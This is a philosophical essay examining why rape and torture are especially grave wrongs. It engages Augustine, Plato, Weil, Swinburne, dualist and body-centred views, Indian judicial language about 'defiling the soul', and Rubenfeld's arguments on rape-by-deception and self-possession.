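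When Alaric's Goths sacked Rome in 410, they raped many women, including Christian virgins consecrated to God. Pagan critics used this against Christianity. Augustine answered them in *The City of God*, but wrote that he cared less about doing so than about how "to comfort our friends". First Things' *Theodicy and Chaste Women* quotes a later passage in which he says his main aim was to keep the women from being ashamed to be alive when they were guilty of nothing.

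Augustine argues that a woman who has been raped has no reason to kill herself, whether purity belongs to the body or to the soul. He says that nobody, however good, can always control what happens to their body, only whether they consent. If a rapist could take purity away, it would be a bodily good like strength, beauty or health, which people can lose without becoming any worse, and it wouldn't be worth risking one's life for. If purity is a virtue of the soul, the woman keeps it whatever the rapist does to her body.

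Augustine argues that a girl loses none of her holiness, even of body, if a clumsy midwife destroys her physical virginity while examining her. But a woman who has vowed chastity loses hers when she sets out to meet a lover, before he touches her.

Augustine's argument easily meets the requirement that an explanation not imply the victim is worth less afterwards. It is also right that nobody is to blame for what someone else does to them without their consent. But it preserves the woman's worth by holding that the rapist did not damage her soul. Anyone who thinks rape is terrible because it harms the soul has to reject this central part of what Augustine told these women.

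Augustine didn't think the victims were untouched, though. He admits that "shame invades even a thoroughly pure spirit", because a woman fears that others will think she consented. In Marcus Dods's Victorian translation, he adds that a victim can't undergo rape without feeling some physical pleasure. Bugbee (2019) points out in *Chaucer's Lucretia and What Augustine Really Said About Rape* that the Latin has "perhaps", but the remark is bad even with that qualification. Augustine's purpose, however, was to separate the body's reactions from consent, a distinction that matters to survivors who feel that their bodies betrayed them.

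VoegelinView's *Rape, Shame, and Guilt in Augustine's City of God* raises a different objection. Some people tell nobody about an assault, so nobody can shame them for it, and they still feel dirty many years later. Fear of what others think doesn't explain this. Redefining purity as a virtue of the soul doesn't help much either, because these people describe a feeling about their bodies.

A feeling of being polluted that a survivor can't shake off, even though she knows it is mistaken, is a real injury. Augustine could reply that feeling polluted doesn't make anyone polluted. That is true, and some survivors may find it a relief, but the rapist can still take away the peace of a woman's soul, even though he can't make it less good. Augustine's own remark about shame allows for injuries like this.

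### The dispute over Lucretia

Romans had long admired Lucretia, a noblewoman whom the king's son, Tarquin, raped. She told her husband and a kinsman, made them promise to avenge her, and killed herself. Augustine had to address her suicide because, if it proved her chastity, Christian women who had chosen to go on living after being raped would seem less chaste.

Augustine begins by defending Lucretia, quoting with approval a Roman speaker who said that "there were two and one committed adultery". He then criticises her suicide. If she was innocent, she killed an innocent woman. If she killed herself because she had secretly consented, which only she could know, she was not the model of chastity that Romans took her for. He concludes that she killed herself out of excessive shame and a Roman appetite for praise, because she was afraid that people would think she had been willing if she lived.

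Many modern readers find this heartless. The historian Peter Brown wrote that Augustine "piles on innuendoes" against her, and the literary scholar Sheila Delany called the passage a "diatribe". Mary Pellauer, who read it alongside reports from people who work with rape victims, wrote that it made her angry.

But Chaucer wrote that Augustine had great compassion for Lucretia, and Bugbee thinks Chaucer understood Augustine better than his critics do. The critics tend to read only one chapter of a thirteen-chapter discussion. Two chapters earlier, Augustine asks what humane person would refuse to forgive women who killed themselves to escape rape. In the chapter on Lucretia, he repeats four times that only one of the two committed adultery, and he objects that she died while Tarquin was merely exiled. Bugbee reads Augustine's suggestion that she consented as a thought experiment.

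Bugbee is probably right that Augustine didn't believe the suggestion, but it was still an odd thing to include in a work meant to comfort. Augustine thought that women felt ashamed after rape because they feared others would suspect them of consenting, yet he raised the same suspicion about the most famous rape victim in Rome. His theory also makes such suspicions hard to disprove, because a woman's purity depends on whether she inwardly consented, which only she can know.

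### A dilemma about harm to the soul

These older views create a problem for anyone who explains the gravity of rape and torture by harm to an immaterial soul.

1. Either a soul comes to harm only through its own consent, or other people can harm it by what they do to the body.
2. If only its own consent can harm it, a rapist doesn't harm his victim's soul, because she hasn't consented. A torturer doesn't harm his victim's soul either, at least as long as the victim holds out.
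3. If other people can harm it through the body, we need to know what the damage is. The damage that Shengold and others describe is to people's ability to think clearly, to make choices of their own and to trust anyone.
4. An account based on autonomy already treats this damage as serious, whether it occurs in a soul or in a brain.
5. So either these acts don't harm the soul, or saying that they do adds nothing to the explanation of why they are so grave.

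Trust fits the fourth step less well than thought and will, because trusting someone isn't the same as choosing. But most of what people choose to do depends on others, so losing trust narrows what a person can do with her life. A woman who can trust nobody can't easily share a home, see a doctor or leave her child with a teacher.

By the second step, a torturer can harm a victim's soul only by making the victim give in. Augustine pairs purity with the fortitude that would "rather endure all ills than consent to evil". If betraying a friend is evil, then a prisoner who names the friend who hid him has consented to evil, and his soul is worse for it. As an explanation of why torture is so bad, this implies that torture harms the souls of only those prisoners who break, and that the harm is partly their own doing. Augustine used the doctrine to clear raped women of blame, but applying it to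 torture would mean blaming victims who break.

A better solution would be to find a kind of damage that one person can do to another's soul through rape or torture, but not just by breaking an arm. It would also have to be more than damage to thought, will or trust. Plato, Simone Weil and Richard Swinburne each offer a possible candidate.

### Pain as a nail

What Socrates says in Plato's *Phaedo*, set on the day he dies, is hard to reconcile with his confidence in court. In Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation, he tells his friends that intense pleasure or pain compels the soul to believe that whatever caused it is completely real. He compares each pleasure or pain to a nail that fastens the soul to the body. The soul comes to share the body's beliefs and habits, and after death it sinks into another body instead of joining what is divine. Socrates calls this the worst evil, worse than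 falling ill.

This describes torture very well. While the interrogator is burning the prisoner's hand, the pain seems more real to the prisoner than his friend or anything he has promised. Just before this passage, Socrates says that the soul becomes an accomplice in its own imprisonment, because its desires bind it to the body. Sussman says something similar about the victim of torture, although Socrates is thinking mainly of people who enjoy themselves too much.

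Much of the evil Socrates describes in the *Phaedo* consists of false beliefs and changed desires, which are damage to thought and will. This evil also doesn't depend on who causes the pain. A kidney stone would fasten the soul to the body as firmly as an interrogator would, and so would a great pleasure. The *Phaedo* adds a harm after death, but to accept it one has to believe in reincarnation. One also has to believe that a torturer can spoil his victim's next life, which seems a cruel addition to what the victim has already suffered.

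### Affliction

The French philosopher Simone Weil distinguished affliction from ordinary suffering in an essay she wrote in 1942. A toothache can be agonising, but once it stops it leaves nothing behind. Affliction uproots someone's whole life, attacking it physically, psychologically and socially, and it leaves on the soul what Weil called the mark of slavery. She believed she had received this mark herself while working in factories in the 1930s.

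Weil noticed that affliction makes innocent people feel the guilt and defilement that criminals should feel but mostly don't. She also thought that affliction gradually makes the soul its accomplice, so that someone who could escape no longer tries to. Her account is perhaps the best explanation of what a survivor may mean by saying that an attack reached her soul. It explains why she feels dirty, which Augustine could not do, and it doesn't imply that she is dirty.

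Affliction doesn't match rape and torture very well, though. Poverty, illness and factory work can cause it, and a rape may not if the victim recovers quickly. The self-hatred and inertia it brings are also plainly injuries to the will, so an account based on autonomy can explain them. But that account leaves out one harm Weil describes. She thinks affliction makes God seem absent, and that the absence becomes final if the soul stops loving, or even wanting to love, during this time. A believer could reasonably consider this worse than any loss of agency, but the explanation won't persuade anyone else, and it makes the worst of the harm depend on how the victim responds.

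In another essay, Weil asks what stops her from blinding a man she passes in the street. Her answer is that she knows it would tear his soul to think that someone was doing him harm. The reason can't be that he would be less of a person, because he would be just as much a person without his eyes. She believes that everyone, from infancy until death, expects at heart that others will do them good and not evil, and that this expectation is what is sacred in them.

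This account distinguishes the prisoner's burn from the cook's, because only the prisoner's burn betrays an expectation of kindness. It also applies to small children, who can't yet direct their own lives but do expect kindness. However, it separates torture from a punch only by degree, and the expectation is a kind of trust, so the account doesn't escape the dilemma. It suggests that trust matters in its own right, not only because people need it to carry out their plans.

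### A soul that the brain can affect

Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, believes that each person has an immaterial soul that interacts with the brain. A burn sets off events in the brain that cause pain in the soul, and a decision in the soul causes events in the brain that move the hand. He compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket, because in ordinary life the soul can't function without a working brain.

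Someone who believes in an immaterial soul doesn't have to agree with Socrates that other people can't harm it. If Swinburne is right, an interrogator can damage a prisoner's soul by damaging his brain, or by hurting and frightening him. Other modern dualists, such as Charles Taliaferro, also think soul and body are closely bound together.

Swinburne's account makes too many things harmful to the soul, since he places the pain of a broken arm or a headache there as well. He can answer that some damage goes deeper than pain because it changes a person's beliefs, desires and character, which he also places in the soul. This is surely right, but such changes matter so much because people think and choose with their beliefs and desires. A materialist who places them in the brain can say the same. Even if Swinburne is right that the damage is in the soul, that does not explain why it is worse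 than a broken arm.

None of these three replies helps with the undiscovered rape. The woman in Gardner and Shute's example feels no pain that could nail her soul to her body, she suffers no affliction, and nothing the man does to her body changes her beliefs or character. A believer might say instead that he showed contempt for a being with an immortal soul. This could explain why the wrong is so serious, but it appeals to the soul's worth, not to any harm done to it. Whether people need souls to have such worth, or to have free will, is a separate question. The dilemma also assumes that soul and body are two things. Followers of Aristotle and Aquinas reject this because they think the soul is the form of the living body.

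### When talk of the soul turns into blame

The Indian judges who wrote in 2013 that a rapist "defiles" the soul were trying to condemn him, but to defile something is to make it dirty, so the word implies that the rape made the victim dirty. "Degrades", the word used in 1996, is ambiguous. It can mean that the rapist treats a woman as if she were low, which is what Hampton thought, or that he actually makes her lower.

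The rest of the 1996 judgment is mixed. The judges insisted that a woman keeps her right to refuse however many men she has slept with. They also complained that society shows little concern for women's "honour", and they argued that no father would endanger his unmarried daughter's reputation and future by making up a rape. That argument helped to convict three rapists, but it assumed that people would think less of a girl for having been raped.

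The belief that nobody else can harm the soul doesn't imply that a victim is stained, but it can still lead people to blame her. Someone who believes it may decide that a devastated woman must have been weak or willing. Weil's point about defilement shows why a judge's choice of words matters. Innocent people may already feel dirty after such an attack, and a survivor who reads in a judgment that a man defiled her soul may take it as official confirmation that she is dirty.

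Indian judges are now supposed to avoid this language. Chief Justice Surya Kant, in *In Re* (2026), directed courts and police to follow a new handbook on sexual offences, which a committee of experts wrote after studying 125 trial court judgments. The committee recommends replacing "degrades the soul of the helpless female" with "causes severe harm to survivor". It also recommends that judges write that the crime caused severe trauma instead of "it destroys the very soul of a helpless woman", a phrase also listed in SCC Online's *"Helpless Woman," "Self-respecting woman," and Other Words Judges Must No Longer Use* (2026). The News Minute's *From 'prosecutrix' to trauma-informed justice* (2026) explains that the committee wants courts to think about dignity and bodily autonomy instead of sexual purity. The committee still praises *Gurmit Singh* as a landmark for telling judges to protect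 victims from humiliating questions.

These replacements no longer imply that the survivor is stained, but "severe harm" and "severe trauma" also lose some of what the judges in 1996 meant to convey. A car crash can cause severe trauma, while a rape the victim never discovers causes none. The committee did better when it replaced "lost her chastity" with a statement that the survivor's bodily autonomy was violated. That statement describes what the rapist did, and it is true however she copes afterwards. The judges in *Gurmit Singh* made a similar point just before they mentioned the soul, writing that a rapist violates his victim's "privacy and personal integrity".

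The handbook is for judges, prosecutors and police officers. A survivor who says that a man hurt her soul isn't calling herself dirty, and nobody needs to correct her.

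## The view that a person is a living body and not its owner

Socrates and Swinburne disagree about whether a torturer can harm his victim's soul, but they agree that the soul and the body are distinct. Some philosophers think this separation is a mistake. On their view, a person is a living human body, so a torturer who burns a prisoner's hand burns the prisoner. In the same way, a rapist acts on a woman directly when he acts on her body, because she is that body.

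Defenders of this view agree about little else. Catholic philosophers such as Patrick Lee and Edward Feser follow Aquinas, for whom the soul is the form of the living body. The Holocaust survivor Jean Améry and philosophers such as Susan Brison, Ann Cahill and J. M. Bernstein start from what violence does to people, and their accounts don't depend on the existence of a soul.

### The one who feels and the one who thinks

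In *Dualistic Delusions* (First Things, 2005), Lee and the legal scholar Robert George argue against what they call body-self dualism, the idea that a person is a consciousness that inhabits or uses a body.

1. People see, hear and feel with their eyes, ears, skin and brains, so sensing is something a body does.
2. Whatever senses is therefore a living body, or in other words an animal.
3. The one who sees the ink on a page is the same one who understands what the words mean.
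4. So whatever understands the words is an animal too.

Dualists such as Swinburne reject the first step because they think the soul does the sensing. Taliaferro (2021), in *In Defense of Integrative Dualism*, quotes A. C. Ewing, who tells readers to put a hand on red-hot iron and note how they feel. Ewing says the throb of pain is nothing like anything a physiologist could observe in the nerves or brain. He is right about how pain seems, but this doesn't show that something other than the living body has the pain. The argument that a person is a living body will probably convince people who already think bodies feel, but hardly any dualists.

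Lee and George also reject materialism. A person can think about dogs in general, not only about a particular dog, and they hold that no physical process could be about something general. They conclude that thought and free choice are immaterial, but they regard this immaterial power as only one aspect of a human being. In *Duel over Dualism*, they reply to Goetz and Taliaferro (2005) by quoting Aquinas's remark that "my soul is not I".

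They develop the argument in *Body-Self Dualism in Contemporary Ethics and Politics* (2008). In "Dueling Dualism", his review of the book for *First Things*, the philosopher John Haldane admires much of it but has doubts about the part on immateriality. He points out that the contents of a tumbler of scotch are alcoholic but the glass isn't. In the same way, a thought might be about something non-physical without being non-physical itself.

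### Whether dualism turns rape into trespass

Lee and George use their argument mainly against abortion and same-sex marriage. In 2016, an essay in Public Discourse, an American online journal, applied a similar argument to rape after a court gave a former Stanford student only six months in jail for sexual assault. The essay draws on *After the Natural Law* by John Lawrence Hill, who argues that freedom, responsibility and human dignity make sense only if a human being is a combination of body and spirit. If a woman were a spirit who owned a body, rape would be an especially bad trespass, the use of her property without permission. The horror that people of all political and religious views feel at rape suggests that they don't think of it as a property crime. The essay also rejects materialism, on the ground that nobody could truly consent without a soul, but whether consent requires a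 soul depends on what free will requires.

The trespass objection works against anyone who thinks of the body as property, as does Gardner and Shute's criticism of self-ownership. But a dualist needn't think of the body that way, because whether people are their bodies is a separate question from whether they own them. A woman is distinct from her baby son, yet she doesn't own him, and someone who hurts him does far worse than damage her property. And a man who believes he is nothing but a living body may still believe that he owns himself.

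Goetz and Taliaferro note that many opponents of slavery were committed dualists, who argued that Africans and Native Americans were united souls and bodies just as Europeans were. These dualists evidently didn't think of an enslaved person's body as just another of that person's possessions that someone else had taken.

Taliaferro calls his view integrative dualism. He believes that a person can survive the death of the body and so isn't identical with it, but that in a healthy life the two function as one. In *Animals, Brains, and Spirits* (1995), he refuses to compare a person in a body to a pilot in a ship or someone wearing a suit. In the 2021 paper, he denies that a person's relation to their body is one of "possession or ownership."

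Taliaferro lists six goods that make up healthy embodiment. A person can feel things through her body and move it at will, and her brain supports her other powers. She knows where she is and what is going on around her, her desires and reasoning fit together, and she accepts her body as her own. He says that losing any of these damages the person. A torturer who leaves a man unable to use his hands has therefore damaged the man himself, and a rapist who leaves a woman loathing her body has damaged the woman herself.

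Taliaferro gives a similar answer to a puzzle from the philosopher Trenton Merricks, who argues that if dualism were true, his wife would be an immaterial soul and he couldn't kiss her, yet he does. Taliaferro replies that "my wife" normally means the whole embodied person, and that is whom Merricks kisses. If so, a rapist also attacks the whole embodied person. Taliaferro can also explain why some survivors feel cut off from their bodies. He thinks trauma can split a person so badly that she really does come to resemble a ghost in a machine, whereas Lee and George have to say that she feels separate from her body but isn't.

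His view is harder to defend when someone lacks this unity for another reason. Taliaferro says his arm would stop functioning as his arm if he lost the power to move it directly. Suppose a man sexually assaults a woman who can neither move nor feel her body below the neck. He wrongs her as gravely as he would anyone else. Lee and George can simply say that he has assaulted her. Taliaferro can answer that the body is still hers because it keeps her alive and she cares about it. But then the unity of movement and feeling can't be what makes the assault so grave.

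The trespass objection therefore fails against a careful dualist, even if Lee and George have the simpler account. The claim that the body is the person has a bigger problem, because it explains why rape isn't trespass but not why it is worse than a broken arm. If the body is the person, a punch or a falling branch that breaks a woman's arm also injures her and not her property, so defenders of the claim have to add something to explain why rape is worse.

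### Torture and the rational animal

In a 2009 article in Public Discourse, the philosopher Christopher Tollefsen adds an account of what torturers intend. He holds that life and health are basic human goods and that nobody should ever intend to damage them in another person, though damaging them as a side effect is sometimes permissible. A court that sends a man to prison may expect his health to suffer, but it isn't trying to make him ill.

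This helps with Pruss's puzzle about fifteen minutes of torture and twenty years in prison. The judge intends to take away the prisoner's freedom, which is a great loss, but, unlike a torturer, doesn't intend to damage his body or mind. The same reasoning would rule out mutilation, and perhaps flogging, which Sussman's theory had trouble explaining.

Tollefsen's idea of health includes both a sound body and "personal integrity", meaning the abilities to judge, to choose and to keep one's emotions in line with one's choices. An injured prisoner may decide to talk to avoid further injury, or the injury may wear him down until he no longer controls what he says. Lee and Tollefsen define torture as intentionally damaging someone's bodily or personal integrity. Interrogators who shackle a man for an hour needn't be trying to cause such damage. But if they combine shackling with nakedness, cold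 water, slaps and lack of sleep for weeks, Tollefsen thinks they are trying to break him down.

The definition is too wide, because a man who tries to break his opponent's jaw in a brawl also intends to damage bodily integrity. Unlike him, the interrogator attacks personal integrity, which is very close to what others call autonomy as a capacity.

Feser (2018), in *Violence in word and action*, is more explicit about this. He argues that torture is wrong because the torturer tries to subvert the victim's intellect and will altogether, and so to "reduce the rational animal to a non-rational animal". He rejects pain and coercion as explanations, because he thinks criminals can deserve painful punishments and a police officer may threaten to shoot a bank robber who won't put down his gun.

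Feser locates the wrong in the attempt, so his explanation covers prisoners like James Finch who never talk. He can also explain why an attack on the will is more serious than an attack on an arm, since reason and will make human beings the kind of animal they are. But Feser thinks that people who answer rational arguments with abuse on the internet also do violence to their opponents' rational nature, so he needs to account for an attack's severity as well as its target. His explanation also can't be extended to the undiscovered rape, because the rapist isn't trying to do anything to the unconscious woman's intellect or will.

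### Desire for a particular person

In *Sexual Desire*, the British philosopher Roger Scruton tried to say what is special about sex. In an exchange with Nussbaum, he complained that her review of the book had ignored its central argument, that persons are "essentially embodied". Scruton treats desire as personal. A hungry man will be satisfied with any loaf, but a man who desires Mary won't be satisfied with her twin sister. He wants Mary herself, in her body, and her smile and blush matter to him because they are hers.

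Protopapadakis quotes Scruton's view that failing, in the midst of desire, to recognise the other person's existence as a person is "an affront, both to him and to oneself". Scruton was writing about perversion in general, but the point applies to rape. A rapist uses one of the most intimate ways of reaching another person while ignoring that person's wishes. This distinguishes rape from a punch, and it holds even if the victim is unconscious and never finds out.

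Benatar's challenge is a problem for this explanation. Scruton thinks separating sex from care and accountability is already perverse, so his account of rape also condemns a good deal of casual sex. In *Sexual Morality*, Primoratz (2001) criticises Scruton's theory and defends the liberal view that valid consent is enough. In *Promiscuity, Paedophilia, Rape, and the Significance of the Sexual*, a philosopher recalls badly needing a view that recognised the harm they had suffered but didn't impose strict rules about sex on everyone.

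Part of Scruton's argument holds without the rest, namely that sex can be a way for people to reveal themselves, even if it isn't always. A woman can therefore think both that sex is hers to share as casually as she likes and that a rapist takes something very personal. This version relies on her authority to decide who gets that close to her, so it does much less to explain the wrong of rape through the nature of desire alone.

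### The first blow

Améry fled from Vienna to Belgium in 1938, joined the resistance and handed out propaganda to German soldiers. The Gestapo caught him in 1943 and tortured him. Ferber (2016), in *Pain as Yardstick*, points out how much Améry wrote about the first blow. He had heard what happened to prisoners and expected interrogation, torture and probably death. But that hadn't prepared him for the moment when someone hit him and he realised he was helpless.

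Améry wrote that in almost every other situation, people who are hurt expect help. A child who falls expects her mother to comfort her, and a patient expects the doctor to relieve his pain. People also expect others to leave their bodies alone unless invited. Bernstein's essay *Torture* (2012) quotes his explanation: "The boundaries of my body are also the boundaries of my self." Améry called this confidence "trust in the world". He thought it broke down at the first blow, which he compared to a rape.

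This explains well why the prisoner's burn differs from the brawler's. Other people in the bar may pull the brawler's opponent off him, but the prisoner discovers that one person can do whatever he likes to another while everyone who might help is far away or on the torturer's side. This discovery also sets torture apart from most accidents, since people usually try to help the victims of a car crash.

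Ferber stresses that Améry blamed society for his lasting unease, not God or an abstraction such as Nothingness. Améry's view therefore doesn't depend on the existence of a soul. It resembles Weil's belief that everyone expects at heart that others will do them good, except that she thought this expectation lasted until death, while Améry was sure he had lost his forever.

Améry wrote, "Whoever was tortured, stays tortured." Bernstein repeats this as a general truth and extends it to rape, but the claim is too strong. Many of the political activists Başoğlu studied never developed PTSD, and some survivors come to trust people again. A person also can't lose trust because of an attack she doesn't know about, so Améry's account is mainly about a harm that such attacks can cause.

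### A self that others help to rebuild

Brison used Améry's account to make sense of her own rape, but she is more hopeful than he is. In *Outliving oneself* (2022), she describes the self as "both autonomous and socially dependent". Other people can take it apart but can also help rebuild it, for instance by listening to a survivor and believing her.

In the issue of *APA Studies on Feminism and Philosophy* that Emerick and Harbin edited in 2023, Cahill quotes Brison's comparison of trauma to a "surd", a nonsensical entry in a series. Someone working through the sequence 2, 4, 6 knows what comes next, but if the next entry makes no sense, it is hard to see how to continue. A survivor may find it just as hard to see how to go on with her life. Cahill has recommended Brison's book to friends and relatives after many kinds of trauma, including car crashes and sudden bereavements, which suggests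 that this kind of breakdown isn't unique to rape.

Brison herself asks: if an attack can annihilate a self, whose self remembers it? The simple answer, if a person is a living body, is that the same human being lived through both the attack and the recovery. The attack broke down her sense of who she was and her ability to carry on with her life.

Cahill's theory needs the same correction. In *Rethinking Rape*, a review of Cahill's book of the same name, Gois says Cahill thinks earlier feminists each left something out. Susan Brownmiller concentrated on violence and overlooked the sexual character of the attack. Catharine MacKinnon held that heterosexuality always serves men, which leaves women no way to exercise their own sexual agency. Cahill sees rape as an affront to someone who acts as a body among other people. It "destroys (if only temporarily)" a woman's embodied agency and therefore,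 she says, her personhood.

Rape is better described as preventing a woman from acting as the person she still is than as destroying her personhood. If it destroyed her personhood, even for a few minutes, there would be nobody there for the rapist to wrong. Cahill is right that this harm is bodily, because people act by speaking, turning away, closing a door or walking home. When nothing a woman says or does makes any difference, she herself is prevented from acting, which is different from losing the use of a tool, as she would if her car broke down.

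### Dignity that others can take away

Bernstein gives the same account of rape and torture. He thinks that neither extreme pain nor lost autonomy fully explains what is wrong with torture, and that Sussman pays too little attention to the body. In his view, people both have bodies and are bodies. They have bodies in that they can generally move them as they like, and they notice that they are bodies when they laugh or cry and can't stop. A woman sobbing at her father's funeral isn't in control of herself, but nothing she could say would express her grief better.

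Ordinarily, a person both is a body and has one, in the sense of controlling it. A torturer takes over that control, so the prisoner is still a body but no longer has it. Bernstein thinks a rapist does something similar when he stops treating the victim's skin as a boundary and turns her capacity for joy and intimacy against her. Bernstein concludes that rape is a form of torture. That goes too far, since a man who rapes an unconscious woman may cause no suffering. But he still doesn't treat her skin as a boundary, so this part of the account applies even to a rape the victim never discovers.

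It also suggests a better answer to Shue's puzzle than fairness did. Soldiers can kill an enemy in self-defence without denying that he is their equal, and they have sometimes honoured him afterwards. Bernstein thinks nobody can rape or torture without denying the victim's equality, because both acts depend on excluding the victim from those who deserve human treatment. This is clearly true of rape, but less clearly true of the Australian officers who beat the car thief. They may have thought of him as a fellow human being and been desperate to find the boy.

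Bernstein's most controversial claim is that people have dignity only because others recognise it in lasting social practices. In his 2013 lecture, he says that humiliation and torture can destroy dignity. He traces the modern idea of dignity to the eighteenth century, when Prussia (1754) and Sweden (1772) abolished judicial torture. Before then, according to the historian Lynn Hunt, whom he cites, people saw a condemned man's pain as a kind of sacrifice that made the community whole again.

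This history may explain how people came to believe in everyone's dignity. But a man tortured by a Prussian court in 1750 had as good a complaint as he would have had in 1760. If dignity exists only where people recognise it, he may have had none for the court to violate. Bernstein could say that people ought to have recognised it, but then something about the man must have given them a reason to. His theory, unlike Hampton's, also comes close to implying that victims are worth less afterwards.

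Lee and George's account is better on this point. They think dignity comes from what a human being is, not from qualities a person can gain or lose, so a torturer can't take it away. They apply this to infants as well.

### What the soul as form adds

That advantage doesn't obviously depend on the soul. Haldane points out that a physicalist who thinks the same animal feels, thinks and acts could accept much of Lee and George's case. He also observes that many moral philosophers believe human beings have a special moral status without taking a view on what persons ultimately are. Such a philosopher can say that Brison was the same living human being throughout, and that her worth never changed.

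Lee and George would reply that without an immaterial power, people would differ from chickens and horses only in degree and would have no special dignity. Even if this is where human worth comes from, it doesn't explain why torture is worse than a punch. Lee and George accept that brain damage can stop people from thinking, but they say this is because thought depends on the brain for sense experience. So on their account, a torturer disrupts what the immaterial power needs to work without injuring the power itself. The person he damages is the whole human being, and Améry and Brison can describe that damage without mentioning a soul.

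The idea of form does provide a ranking of human powers, with reason and will near the top. Without some such ranking, "the body is the person" gives no reason to consider a broken will worse than an injured arm. But an account based on autonomy would rank these powers in the same order, since people use reason and will to decide what to do with everything else. To explain why sex is especially important, Lee and George appeal to husband and wife becoming "one flesh" in marriage. Readers who don't share their view of marriage will need another explanation of why rape is so grave.

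### Agency as something bodily

Philosophers who rely on autonomy can seem to think of a person as a will inside a body, giving it orders, and Bernstein criticises them for this. He suspects that by basing dignity on the rational will, they encouraged contempt for people whom society associated with the body, and so contributed to racism and sexism. The dualists who campaigned against slavery don't fit this account well, since they saw the body as even less a part of the person than these philosophers did.

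Valuing autonomy doesn't require accepting the picture of a person as the owner of a body. A woman normally just walks, without sending her legs instructions. If people act as bodies, authority over what happens to one's body is authority over what happens to oneself, not over a piece of equipment. This explains why rape isn't trespass and why an undiscovered rape is still a wrong. It also explains why a surgeon can cut into a patient, or a boxer punch an opponent, without wronging them, since the patient and the opponent have agreed to it. Saying only that the body is the person leaves this out.

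Améry, Brison and Bernstein still describe some of the harm better. A man who has lost his trust in the world may make good decisions but never feel at home anywhere again. A woman's body may have reacted during a rape in ways that she finds shameful. Augustine would correctly tell her that a reaction isn't consent, but Bernstein can explain why this may be little comfort. Her involuntary reactions are part of her, just as tears are, and the rapist forced her to expose them to someone she would never have chosen.

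## Why some violations of autonomy are grave and others slight

A salesman grabs a woman's hand and shakes it after she has put it behind her back. If she has authority over what happens to her body, he has violated that authority, but the wrong is minor. A pickpocket also overrides her will, as does a swindler who sells her a worthless pension, or a judge who sends her to prison for tax evasion. The judge may be right to do so. If rape and torture are wrong because they override someone's will, we still need to explain why they are so much worse than an unwanted handshake.

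The philosopher Alan Goldman, who thinks no moral rules apply specially to sex, says that rape is grave because it is an "extreme violation of a person's body". Morgan objects that this doesn't explain what makes the violation extreme. It might be extreme because rapists attack the most intimate parts of the body. But people seem to regard those parts as intimate largely because of their role in sex, and Goldman can't appeal to that role if sex has no special moral importance.

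### If rape violates autonomy, lying to get sex should be rape

In 2010 a court in Jerusalem convicted a man of rape because he had posed as a Jewish bachelor who wanted a serious relationship. He denied having said he was Jewish, and Israel's Supreme Court later reduced his sentence. Rubenfeld (2013) uses the case in *The Riddle of Rape-by-Deception and the Myth of Sexual Autonomy* to argue that autonomy is the wrong way to think about rape.

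1. Many judges and legal scholars define rape as sex without consent. They say that the law against it protects sexual autonomy, the right to decide whether, and with whom, to have sex.
2. In nearly every other area of law, consent obtained by deception doesn't count. A man who gets into a house by pretending to read the meter is trespassing, and a man who touches a woman while posing as her doctor commits battery.
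3. So if rape is sex without consent, having sex with someone by deceiving them is rape.
4. But American courts have mostly held that it isn't, and most people seem to agree with them.
5. So what is wrong with rape must be something other than the violation of sexual autonomy.

A few states, such as Tennessee, count some sex obtained by fraud as rape. Rubenfeld thinks that doing so generally would have absurd results. Suppose a seventeen-year-old girl gets a man to sleep with her by telling him she is eighteen. He may be guilty of statutory rape, but she would also be guilty of raping him. In a 2009 case, a woman's former boyfriend wrote an online advertisement in which she seemed to be asking for a violent sexual encounter. A man answered it, went to her house and raped her, and later claimed he had thought he was acting out her fantasy. Both men received sixty-year sentences. If sex by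 deception is rape and the attacker's story was true, he was also a victim of rape.

Less dramatic deceptions are common, such as dyeing one's hair, hiding one's age or pretending to like a partner's friends. Rubenfeld admits that deceiving someone into sex can be humiliating and dangerous, and he would make it a crime to conceal a sexually transmitted disease. But he doesn't think the law should punish every lie that leads to sex, whatever the offence is called.

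### Taking possession of someone's body

Rubenfeld imagines John and Jane arguing about whether there is a right to "smoking autonomy". John says there is and Jane says there isn't, so John forces a cigar into her mouth. Jane can object to this without accepting that the right exists. Similarly, Rubenfeld says, a person can oppose rape without believing in a right to sexual autonomy.

This is a good argument against basing the wrong of rape on a right to pursue the sex life one wants. But it doesn't count against understanding autonomy as authority, since John has violated Jane's authority over her own mouth. The example still leaves unexplained why rape is so much worse than what John did.

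Rubenfeld answers that rape violates self-possession, meaning basic physical control of one's own body. Nobody's control is complete, since people blush, fall ill and trip, but a person loses self-possession only when someone else takes over her body so thoroughly that it is "in an elemental sense no longer your own". His clearest examples are slavery and torture. An enslaved person's body must serve the owner's purposes, and a torturer causes such pain or terror that the victim can no longer control his own body. Rape is like slavery in that the victim's body serves someone else's pleasure, and like torture in that the rapist may hold her down and terrify her.

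These comparisons suggest why deception is different. A man who works sixteen hours a day because his employer lied about the pay is a victim of fraud, but he isn't a slave. A prisoner who is tricked into confessing to an interrogator posing as a friendly cellmate hasn't been tortured. Rubenfeld also prefers self-possession, as an explanation, to the idea of treating people as objects. A woman who rolls her sleeping husband over to stop the dog jumping onto the bed briefly treats him as an object, but he has little to complain about.

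Rubenfeld thinks his view can explain why rape is worse than a punch without treating the victim as ruined. He rejects phrases such as "soul-murder" because they imply that the rapist has a moral power he doesn't have. But he admits in a footnote that he hasn't worked out whether kidnapping, or John's trick with the cigar, violates self-possession. This is a serious gap, because the forced cigar looks like a small version of the same wrong, and he thinks people either have self-possession or don't.

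### Whether force can replace consent

Rubenfeld holds that rape requires force, which he defines broadly enough to include drugging people, locking them up, holding them down or threatening to do so. He doesn't require the victim to resist. His view implies that a head teacher who threatens to expel a seventeen-year-old unless she has sex with him does not commit rape. Patricia Falk, in *Not Logic but Experience*, criticises him for excluding this kind of coercion. Rubenfeld (2013), in *Rape-by-Deception*, replies that the law can and should punish many sexual acts that aren't rape, such as a prison guard having sex with an inmate. That may satisfy someone who worries about abusers going free, but the pupil's complaint still seems closer to that of a rape victim than to that of a worker whose employer lied about his wages.

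Ramachandran (2013) argues in *Delineating the Heinous* that if self-possession means exclusive physical control over one's body, it is as elusive an ideal as sexual autonomy. Rubenfeld answers that he never meant exclusive control, but he agrees that whether one person has taken possession of another is partly a matter of social meaning. A purely physical description can't capture what it is to have sex forced on you. This makes his view less like a simple test of force than it first appears.

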